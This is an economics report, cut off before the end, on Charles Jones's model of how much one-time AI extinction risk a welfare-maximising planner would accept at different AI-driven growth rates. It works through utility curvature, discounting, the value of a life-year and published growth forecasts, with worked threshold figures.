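# How Much Extinction Risk from AI a Planner Would Accept at Different Growth Rates

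## The planner's choice and how the threshold is calculated

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make economies grow several times faster than they do today, but a substantial part of the AI research community warns that it could also cause human extinction. Economists have weighed the growth against the risk by calculating a risk threshold (δ*), the highest one-time probability of human extinction at which a planner who cares about everyone's welfare still prefers to adopt AI. The threshold depends on how fast AI would make the economy grow, and at least as much on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

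In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2023) models the planner's choice as a single gamble. If the planner refuses AI, consumption per person keeps growing at its old rate. If the planner adopts it, every human dies immediately with probability δ; otherwise everyone survives, the danger is over, and consumption grows faster forever. The published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also ask how much risk a planner would accept. They call the answer the "socially tolerable p(doom)", after the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

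The planner is an imagined decision-maker whose only aim is to maximise the expected sum of everyone's discounted wellbeing, including that of people not yet born. The planner has no rivals or voters, and in the basic version cannot wait for a safer AI or pay for safety research. Jones's paper also contains a simpler model, in which the planner chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI. That model requires a figure for the yearly risk, and Jones admits that the ones he tries are "completely made up". The yes-or-no version avoids this problem because one can solve for the highest acceptable risk without knowing the actual risk.

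### Growth and discounting

Growth here means the yearly rate at which consumption per person rises. At 2 percent a year consumption doubles about every 35 years; at 10 percent it doubles about every seven. The baseline growth rate without AI (g0) is 2 percent, which is roughly the American record. According to Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese edition of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, GDP per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and unusually steadily. (The author's note there adds that Jones has been on leave since 30 June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic. Both versions of the threshold paper are older than that.)

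The growth rate with AI (gAI) varies from case to case, but it always lasts forever, which is a strong assumption. An economy growing at 10 percent for a century ends up with about 22,000 times its initial consumption per person. Whether such a large increase matters depends on how much the planner values the later doublings and how heavily the planner discounts the years in which they arrive.

Discounting means giving less weight to wellbeing the later it comes. A planner who adds up wellbeing over an endless future needs it to keep the sum finite. Growiec and Prettner describe what happens otherwise: a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, a future that ends at any date has only finite value, and no burst of growth can make up the difference. In Jones's model the effective discount rate (D) has three parts:

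D = time preference − birth rate + death rate

Time preference is the planner's impatience. Births raise the weight of the future by adding people who will enjoy future consumption, and deaths lower it by removing people. Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1 percent a year and the death rate at 1 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. D is then 2 percent a year. At that rate, wellbeing 35 years from now counts about half as much as wellbeing today, and wellbeing a century from now counts about 14 percent as much.

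That is a fairly ordinary choice. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, says the American and British governments use discount rates of roughly 2 to 4 percent, and expects longtermists, who give distant generations nearly full weight, to choose a rate below 1 percent.

### Utility and the meaning of zero

Economists use the word utility for a numerical measure of wellbeing, and a utility function turns an amount of consumption into such a number. Jones uses a standard family of functions with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

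u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), if γ is above 1

u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

Here c is consumption per person, ln is the natural logarithm and ū is a constant. The parameter γ is the curvature, also called relative risk aversion (Growiec and Prettner write it θ). It sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When someone's consumption doubles, the value to them of one more dollar falls to half its previous level if γ = 1, a quarter if γ = 2, and an eighth if γ = 3.

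When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Utility is bounded for any γ above 1, meaning that each doubling adds less than the one before and the total can never exceed the constant ū. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement about how much risk to accept.

In most economic problems, adding a constant such as ū to every utility number changes no one's choices. It matters here because one possible outcome is extinction, which leaves nobody to have any utility. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. That number is arbitrary, since only the gap between life and death matters, but it means life must have positive utility for anyone to prefer it to death. Without ū, utility is negative at every level of consumption when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, for example, it is −1 at today's consumption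 (c = 1), −0.5 at double that consumption, and −0.1 at ten times that consumption. Getting richer would raise people's utility but never above that of being dead, so the planner would prefer extinction.

Adding a large enough ū fixes this. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain the same step in a model of medical spending. In that model, lifetime utility is utility per year multiplied by the number of years, so how much a person will give up for one more year depends on the level of yearly utility. A larger ū makes survival more valuable relative to consumption. It also lowers the level of consumption at which utility is zero and being alive is worth no more than being dead.

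Empirical estimates of γ vary widely. Hall and Jones chose 2, based on research on saving, asset prices and labour supply. They also cite studies in which the value people place on their lives grew about twice as fast as income, as expected if γ = 2. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish large estimates, they found a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. Both log utility (γ = 1) and γ = 3 are therefore reasonable choices.

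This evidence applies only loosely to the planner's problem. Elminejad and colleagues looked at studies that separate dislike of risk from willingness to shift consumption over time, whereas a single γ determines both in Jones's function. All such estimates also come from people making decisions at existing consumption levels, so none are based on choices between fifty times and five hundred times today's living standards.

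### What a year of life is worth

To fix the size of ū, Jones asks how much consumption people would give up for a year of life. The value of a life-year (v) expresses this in years of a person's own consumption:

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

The numerator is the wellbeing from being alive for a year and consuming c. The denominator is c multiplied by marginal utility, u′(c), which is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. If every dollar added as much wellbeing as the last one, v would be exactly 1. It is higher because the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, add far more wellbeing than the last few thousand.

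Data for v come from how people trade money against small risks of death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) summarises those trades. The US Department of Transportation defines it as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. In an example from *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions*, 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, so on average one of them will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the group would pay $9 million to avoid one death, so the VSL is $9 million.

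Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, or $250,000 per year of life. He takes annual consumption per person to be about $40,000, so a year of life is worth a little over six years of consumption, which he rounds to v = 6.

The inputs have changed since then, but the result has changed fairly little. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, kept the $10 million but used consumption of $56,000, which makes a remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption, or 4.5 years of consumption for each of 40 remaining years. The $10 million now looks low. The transport department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated annually) gives $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED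 series *Per Capita Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2025) shows consumption of $58,499 per person in 2024. With the 2024 figures and 40 remaining years, v is 5.9 (own calculation).

Dividing by 40 counts every remaining year equally, though the planner discounts later years. Discounting the 40 years at 2 percent would give a v of about 9 with Jones's original inputs (own calculation), and rising consumption would lower this slightly. A v of 6 seems a reasonable middle value for a range of perhaps 4.5 to 9.

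Once v is known, the constant follows. If we count consumption in units of today's level, so that c = 1 now, then ū = 6 for log utility, and ū = 6 + 1/(γ − 1) for higher curvature. That gives a ceiling of 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3. Yearly wellbeing at different levels of consumption then looks like this (own calculation):

| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
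|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |

With γ = 2, a person today already has six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that consumption could provide. Doubling their consumption would close half of the remaining gap. With log utility, raising consumption from ten to a hundred times today's level adds as much wellbeing as raising it from today's level to ten times that level.

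### From welfare to the threshold

The derivation has three steps. The first is to write down yearly wellbeing along a growth path. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, then after t years it is e^(gt), and for γ above 1 the wellbeing of each person alive is

ū − e^(−(γ−1)gt) / (γ − 1)

This is the ceiling minus a shortfall, and the shortfall shrinks as people get richer.

The second step is to discount each year at rate D and add up all the years from now on. A constant ū discounted at rate D adds up to ū/D. The shortfall shrinks at rate (γ − 1)g because of growth, and discounting reduces it at rate D on top of that, so it adds up to a smaller amount. The total is welfare, U:

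U(g) = ū/D − 1 / [(γ − 1) × (D + (γ − 1)g)]

The first term is what humanity would get if everyone lived at the ceiling from today. The second is the cost of having to climb there. Growth appears only in the second term, so the most that faster growth can do is reduce that cost to nothing. (Strictly, one should multiply the whole expression by the size of the initial population. That number cancels in the next step, so a planet of a thousand people and a planet of eight billion have the same threshold.)

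The third step is to compare the two options. Refusing AI yields U(g0) for certain. Adopting it yields U(gAI) with probability 1 − δ, and zero with probability δ, because death has zero utility and extinction leaves nobody to add up. The planner adopts AI if

(1 − δ) × U(gAI) > U(g0)

At the threshold the two sides are equal. Solving for δ gives

δ* = 1 − U(g0) / U(gAI)

In the lecture notes of Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series where Jones presented the model, the maximum acceptable risk is "one minus the ratio of utilities in the two scenarios". If AI would raise total welfare by a quarter, the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it is 0.8, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 20 percent.

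The planner adds up individual lives, so for this planner a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as a certainty that 10 percent of people die. This assumption is contestable, and Jones acknowledges that many people feel the chance of extinction is worse and that accounting for their view could lower the threshold.

To get numbers, one needs values for everything except γ and gAI. These are Jones's, and they are the baseline throughout:

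| Quantity | Symbol | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life-year | v | 6 years of consumption |
| Effective discount rate | D | 2 percent a year |
| Growth without AI | g0 | 2 percent a year |
| Death rate | m | 1 percent a year, with or without AI |

Suppose γ = 2 and AI raises growth to 10 percent. The ceiling ū is 7, so living at the ceiling forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350.

Without AI, the cost of the climb is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves welfare of 325.

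With AI, the cost of the climb is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves welfare of 341.7.

The ratio of 325 to 341.7 is 0.951, so δ* is 4.9 percent, which matches Jones's table. The planner takes the gamble at a 4 percent chance of extinction but not at 6 percent.

Growth five times as fast justifies so little risk because humanity already gets 325 of a possible 350 when it grows at 2 percent a year. The AI in this example removes two-thirds of the shortfall, reducing it from 25 to 8.3, but the planner would have to risk all 325 to gain another 16.7.

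The uncertainty about v does not change the threshold much. In the example, the threshold rises to 6.25 percent with v at 4.5 and falls to 3.4 percent with v at 9 (own calculation). Curvature has a larger effect, as the log case shows.

### The short formula for log utility

When γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the algebra becomes simpler. Yearly wellbeing after t years is v + gt, because the logarithm of e^(gt) is just gt. Discounted and added up, that comes to v/D + g/D². Putting this into the threshold formula and cancelling leaves one line:

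δ* = (gAI − g0) / (gAI + vD)

This formula holds as long as AI leaves the death rate unchanged. The numerator is the extra growth that AI brings, in percentage points a year. The denominator is growth with AI plus the value of a life-year (v) multiplied by the effective discount rate (D). In the baseline, vD is 6 × 2 percent, or 12 percent. If growth with AI is 10 percent, the threshold is 8 / (10 + 12), or 36 percent (own calculation), more than seven times the threshold at γ = 2. Jones reports 35 percent because he used γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility.

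vD is the part of the stake that does not depend on growth. A higher v means that life is worth more even at today's living standards, so the planner has more to lose and the threshold falls. A higher g0 also lowers the threshold, because a world that is getting richer without AI has less need of it.

The effect of D depends on the curvature of utility. With log utility, a more patient planner accepts more risk. Lowering D from 2 percent to 1 percent raises the threshold for 10 percent growth from 36 to 50 percent. With γ = 2, the same change lowers the threshold from 4.9 to 3.5 percent (own calculation). Under log utility, the fast-growing world pulls further ahead of the slow one every year, and patience gives those later years more weight. With γ = 2, utility is bounded, and both worlds end up close to the ceiling. Patience then gives more weight to years in which faster growth adds little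 but extinction would still lose nearly everything.

### A verdict on a gamble, not an estimate of the danger

The threshold δ* and the actual risk δ are both probabilities of extinction, but the threshold depends only on growth rates and preferences, while the actual risk depends on the technology and on how carefully people handle it. A threshold of 4.9 percent is therefore not an estimate of how likely AI is to kill anyone. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. His paper presents the models as a way to see which assumptions matter.

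Estimates of the risk itself come from surveys and individual judgement. Jones's 2025 paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, with means above 10 percent. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, cites several others, including 10 percent over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord and more than 10 percent before 2070 from Joseph Carlsmith. Shulman and Thornley warn that machine-learning researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed only slightly.

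Such a figure can be compared with a threshold only if both describe the same event. Ord's 10 percent, for instance, is a 50 percent chance that AI reaches human level by 2120, multiplied by a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Jones's planner already has the AI and is deciding whether to switch it on, so the comparable figure is closer to 20 percent than to 10. But Ord counts any catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, even if some people survive, while δ covers only human extinction.

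## Modest gains: a one-off productivity rise, and growth of 3 to 5 percent

One of the lowest published estimates of AI's economic effect is a rise in output of about 1 percent over ten years. For that gain alone, the planner would accept at most a 0.14 percent risk of extinction under log utility, and less if γ is higher. The planner would accept more risk for a lasting rise in the growth rate, even a small one.

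### Where the 1 percent comes from

The estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in economics that year. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in costs in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the percentage saving multiplied by that part's share of GDP. For example, a 10 percent saving on tasks that make up 5 percent of GDP raises productivity by 0.5 percent. Acemoglu therefore needs to know the share of GDP that AI will affect and the average saving there.

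To estimate the share of GDP affected, Acemoglu starts from a study that used GPT-4 to judge how much of each of some 19,000 work tasks AI could take on. He counts a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities. Weighted by wages, exposed tasks make up 20 percent of American work. But a firm will automate an exposed task only if the machine is cheaper than the worker. A separate study of computer vision found that automation would be cheaper for 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years, and Acemoglu applies that figure to all AI because he has no better one. Multiplying the two percentages gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

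He estimates the saving by averaging the results of two experiments. People who used ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant worked about 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent. Labour makes up a little over half the costs in the exposed industries, so total costs fall by 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a ten-year gain of 0.66 percent in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expects smaller savings on tasks such as diagnosing a patient, where success is harder to define. Firms would also invest more, so GDP would rise by 0.93 to 1.16 percent. A stronger investment response raises the GDP gain to as much as 1.56 percent,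 but he points out that the additional investment comes out of consumption and does not increase welfare further. A 1 percent rise in consumption is therefore a fair summary of his estimate.

The method is sound for small changes, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's numbers with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same formula. Aghion and Bunel assume that 60 percent of GDP is exposed to AI, that half of that share is profitable to automate, and that labour costs there fall by 40 percent. Each input is at most three times Acemoglu's, but together they produce a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, ten times his estimate.

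Acemoglu's evidence is also old for this field. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5. Jones cites tests by the evaluation group METR in which the best AI models of mid-2024 had a 50 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person 11 minutes. Two years later, the best models had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. Acemoglu has nonetheless kept to his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives it as a rise in TFP of roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade. The estimate also leaves out any effect of AI on scientific discovery, because Acemoglu thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. Over a longer period, that omission matters a great deal, since new ideas could raise the growth rate.

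### What the planner would risk for it

Suppose AI makes everyone's consumption 1 percent higher from today onwards, and growth stays at 2 percent. The planner would then accept an extinction risk of at most 0.14 percent with log utility, 0.08 percent with γ = 2 and 0.05 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation).

One can check the log figure by hand. A year of life today is worth six years of consumption. That value rises as people get richer, and it averages seven over the planner's discounted future. One percent of a year's consumption is therefore worth one seventh of 1 percent of a year of life, or 0.14 percent. With γ = 2, welfare without AI is 325, which is 25 short of the ceiling. Making everyone 1 percent richer cuts the shortfall by about 1 percent, or 0.25, which is 0.08 percent of 325.

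These thresholds are small, but under log utility a planner who counts lives this way would still accept the equivalent of about 11 million deaths, in a world of eight billion, for a 1 percent rise in living standards.

Acemoglu's gain would also take ten years to arrive in full. If it builds up evenly over that time, the highest risk the planner would accept with log utility falls from 0.14 to 0.13 percent. Aghion and Bunel's larger TFP estimate, multiplied by 1.75 as Acemoglu does to get from TFP to GDP, implies a rise in output of about 12 percent. If consumption rose by that much at once, the planner would accept a risk of 1.6 percent with log utility, 0.8 percent with γ = 2 and 0.5 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation).

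### Why a lasting rise in growth is worth more

An economy that grows at 2.1 percent a year instead of 2 percent is 1 percent richer after ten years, which is about the gain Acemoglu expects from AI. It is 5 percent richer after fifty years and 10 percent richer after a century. Someone watching the first decade could not tell whether AI had delivered a one-off gain or a permanently higher growth rate. But a planner with log utility would accept an extinction risk of up to 0.13 percent if the extra growth stops after ten years, and up to 0.71 percent if it lasts forever.

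The full set of thresholds for growth up to 5 percent looks like this (own calculation, using the formula from the previous section):

| What AI does | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises consumption by 1 percent, once | 0.14% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Raises growth to 2.1 percent | 0.71% | 0.19% | 0.08% |
| Raises growth to 2.5 percent | 3.4% | 0.85% | 0.37% |
| Raises growth to 3 percent | 6.7% | 1.5% | 0.65% |
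| Raises growth to 4 percent | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Raises growth to 5 percent | 17.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

Taken at face value, AI researchers' median risk estimates of 5 or 10 percent exceed every threshold in the last two columns. With log utility, a 5 percent risk becomes acceptable once AI raises growth above about 2.7 percent, and a 10 percent risk once it raises growth above about 3.6 percent.

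How much compounding matters depends on γ. With logarithmic utility, permanently raising growth from 2 to 3 percent is worth as much to the planner as a single, immediate 65 percent rise in consumption. The equivalent rise is 25 percent with γ = 2 and 15 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation). Most of the extra consumption arrives after people are already much richer than today, when a planner with γ = 3 places little value on it.

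### Who expects growth in this range

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but doubt that double-digit growth will follow soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call growth of 4 to 5 percent a "much more reasonable baseline" for the next 10 to 15 years. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

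They advise asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate this implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, though it seems like a lot to most people. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Moll and Imas show that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth if machines replace labour across the economy, because labour then stops being the bottleneck. But they argue that several things would have to happen together. Automation would have to be fast and reach every sector. People would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, instead of shifting their money to things that remain scarce, such as land or personal attention. Someone would have to be able to buy the output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI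 would also have to automate research without causing cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain. Moll has bet $40,000 on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins if American GDP per person never grows by 15 percent in a single year before the end of 2033.

The 4 to 5 percent figure covers only 10 to 15 years, whereas the growth rates in the table are permanent. If growth rises to 5 percent for 15 years and then returns to 2 percent, people end up 57 percent richer than if it had stayed at 2 percent. The planner's thresholds are then 5.3 percent with log utility, 2.1 percent with γ = 2 and 1.1 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation). The log-utility threshold is less than a third of the 17.6 percent for permanent 5 percent growth. With γ = 3, the threshold is already close to the 1.3 percent for permanent growth, so it makes little difference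 whether the faster growth continues after 15 years.

Most forecasters who give a number expect even slower growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. In every group, the median respondent expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2 percent in typical medium-run forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters. When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected about 4 percent. These figures are for total GDP, which includes population growth, so the difference from the usual forecast matters more here than the level. If the extra half point a year lasted, the threshold for acceptable extinction risk would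 be 3.4 percent with log utility and 0.85 percent with γ = 2.

Karger and colleagues report that most of the experts' disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it was about how fast AI would progress. The main reason economists give for expecting modest effects from such capable machines therefore deserves a close look.

### The weak-links argument

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the working-paper version of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, bases his case for slow gains on "weak links". Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and doing one very well does not make up for doing another badly. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as the machines of the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, for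 example, but a person still has to decide which one.

The model behind the argument comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

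(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by 18 percent. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Timothy Taylor, the journal's managing editor, reports a similar calculation from the published article, in which replacing cognitive labour raises GDP by 19 percent even if it makes up half of all inputs.

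Like Acemoglu's smaller gain, an 18 percent gain is a one-off. If it arrived at once, the thresholds would be 2.3 percent with log utility, 1.2 percent with γ = 2 and 0.74 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation). A planner with γ = 3 would accept slightly more risk for this single jump than for 3 percent growth forever.

The result is sensitive to σ. Automating the same third of GDP raises output by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75. The historical evidence is also less reliable than the precise figures suggest. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". From the answers they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at their respective tasks. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that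 minimum drops to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up the discovery of ideas, which speeds up automation further. If AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent by 2075. A slow rise is worth much less to the planner than an immediate one. If growth rose evenly from 2 to 2.5 percent over fifty years and then stayed there, the threshold would be 2.2 percent with log utility and 0.37 percent with γ = 2, compared with 3.4 and 0.85 percent if the same rise came at once (own calculation).

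In their second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth starts at 4.2 percent and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones's slides for a Stanford reunion in May 2026, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), show a faster version in which growth reaches 13 percent. So the weak-links model alone does not limit growth to 5 percent. In the journal article, Jones writes that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, though he expects this to take decades.

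### What happens when the last weak links go

The long-run result depends on whether any essential tasks remain that only people can do. Suppose 5 percent of tasks can never be automated, and machines become infinitely good at the rest. With σ = 0.3, output ends up about 3.6 times as high, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. This is still a one-off gain, and it would take decades to arrive. If it came all at once, the planner would accept a risk of 15.5 percent with log utility, 5.3 percent with γ = 2 and 2.4 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation). But if machines can do every task, labour no longer limits output, and growth in the model explodes.

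Critics of Jones and Tonetti think the second outcome is more likely and will come sooner. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker around 2030, and growth far above 10 percent by 2040. Scarce energy might still slow the economy, but building power plants takes less time than raising and training skilled workers. The date is the weak point of his case, because he extrapolates from fast progress on cognitive tasks to physical work, and admits that training robots for many particular jobs may remain expensive.

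Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model raise productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding up production, because that would be most profitable. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms could multiply by investing in them, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour. The model also has no separate channel through which AI improves AI. Coey offers these points as possible extensions and has not modelled how much difference they would make.

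Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered production bottlenecks among nine objections to very fast growth and concluded that none decisively rules it out. Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with this conclusion, which is weaker than a prediction that such growth will happen. The two sides mainly disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Moll and Imas add another reason to doubt very fast growth, which is that people may keep paying for work because a person does it.

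## Ten percent growth: Jones's two models

If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 36 percent with log utility, but only 4.9 percent with γ = 2 and 1.9 percent with γ = 3. Jones uses 10 percent as his main example and says that such a high rate gives AI the benefit of the doubt. In the growth models he uses, how fast living standards rise depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. To raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, the research workforce would have to grow at least five times as fast as it does today, which could hardly happen unless machines did much of the research.

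Jones's paper models this case in two ways, one of which is the single gamble described earlier. In the other, simpler model, the planner chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. That model produced the paper's most quoted result, a one-in-three chance of extinction, which became the subject of a press dispute in 2026 when Jones joined Anthropic.

### The single gamble

The table gives the risk thresholds for 10 percent growth, with those for 5 percent growth for comparison. Jones calculated the 10 percent figures for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. The others were calculated for this report using his formula.

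| Curvature (γ) | Threshold at 5 percent growth | Threshold at 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| 1.01 | 17.2% | 35% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.9% |

Doubling growth from 5 to 10 percent doubles the threshold under log utility, but raises it by only about half if γ is 2 or 3.

Most of the drop in the last column happens between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5. At γ = 1.1 the threshold has already fallen to 26 percent (own calculation). The evidence on γ does not settle where in that range people are. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. At that value the threshold is 10.3 percent, almost the same as the higher of the two median risk estimates in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. A planner who believed the risk was 10 percent would adopt the AI at γ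 = 1.5 and refuse it at γ = 1.6, where the threshold is 8.6 percent (own calculation), and no study of saving or insurance can measure γ precisely enough to distinguish those two values.

### Why richer people risk less

As people get richer, the value of a life-year (v) rises, and γ determines how fast. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, Jones's formula for v becomes

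v = 6 + ln c, if γ = 1

v = 7c − 1, if γ = 2

v = 6.5c² − 0.5, if γ = 3

All three give a v of 6 at today's consumption. At twice today's consumption, v is 6.7, 13 and 25.5 respectively. At ten times, it is 8.3, 69 and about 650.

If consumption did not otherwise grow, the highest extinction risk worth taking for a permanent 1 percent rise in everyone's consumption would be 1 percent divided by v. Today that limit is 0.17 percent, whatever γ is. For people ten times as rich, it is 0.12 percent under log utility, 0.014 percent with γ = 2 and 0.0015 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation). AI that delivers 10 percent growth makes people ten times as rich within 23 years. After that, a planner with γ = 3 would accept almost no extinction risk for further growth.

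Putting a dollar value on a year of life helps in judging which version is believable. With Jones's figure of $40,000 for average consumption, a year of life is worth $240,000 today. Someone who consumed ten times as much would value a year of life at $3.3 million under log utility, $28 million with γ = 2 and $260 million with γ = 3 (own calculation). The last figure looks implausible, but nobody has observed a whole society that rich.

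Smaller changes in income provide some evidence about γ. At today's consumption, a 1 percent rise in consumption raises the amount people would pay to avoid a given risk of death by γ + 1/v percent, which is about 1.2 percent under log utility, 2.2 percent with γ = 2 and 3.2 percent with γ = 3 (own calculation). The estimate of about 2 percent from the studies Hall and Jones cite fits γ = 2 best. If that pattern continued at much higher incomes, it would favour the 4.9 percent threshold over the 36 percent one.

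### When the growth comes

Jones assumes that growth jumps to 10 percent immediately and stays there forever. Both assumptions are doubtful, and each matters to a different kind of planner.

Suppose the 10 percent growth lasts only 20 years and then falls back to 2 percent. People end up about five times as rich as they would have been without AI. The threshold under log utility falls from 36.4 to 15.9 percent. With γ = 2 it falls only from 4.9 to 4.5 percent, and with γ = 3 it stays at about 1.9 percent (own calculation). It changes little in these two cases because utility is bounded and is already close to its ceiling when the fast growth ends.

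If growth instead rises evenly from 2 to 10 percent over 15 years and then stays at 10 percent forever, the threshold under log utility falls by only about a tenth, to 33 percent. With γ = 2 the threshold falls by more than a fifth, to 3.8 percent, and with γ = 3 by nearly a third, to 1.3 percent (own calculation). The drop is larger with high γ because the planner then gains most in the first years, while people are still about as rich as today, and growth is still building up in those years.

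The main uncertainty for a log planner is therefore whether AI can keep an economy growing at 10 percent for many decades, while for a planner with γ = 3 it is how quickly that growth would begin. The weak-links argument implies a slow start but not necessarily a low final growth rate, so it is a stronger objection to taking risks at γ = 3 than under log utility.

### Running a dangerous AI for a chosen time

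In Jones's simpler model, AI raises consumption by a fixed percentage for every year it runs, but each of those years also carries the same small risk of extinction. He writes δ for this yearly hazard as well. It appears as h here, to keep it apart from the one-time risk. If the AI runs for T years at growth rate g, then

consumption rises to c = e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT)

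All the growth and danger arrive immediately, and survivors then live at the new level of consumption forever. The "years" therefore measure how intensively people use the AI. Because every future year is alike, the discount rate and population size cancel out of the decision. Without AI, living standards do not grow in this model, whereas they grow at 2 percent in the single gamble.

The planner decides by comparing what one more year of AI adds with what it puts at risk. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, the first year adds 10 percent to consumption. The cost is a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth six years of consumption for every year, or 6 percent of consumption. Running the AI is worth it. As people get richer v rises, and the cost of another year rises with it. When v reaches 10 the cost has caught up with the gain, and the planner switches the AI off. In general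 the planner stops when

v = g / h

Jones calls the ratio on the right the AI benefit-cost ratio. His results for growth of 10 percent are:

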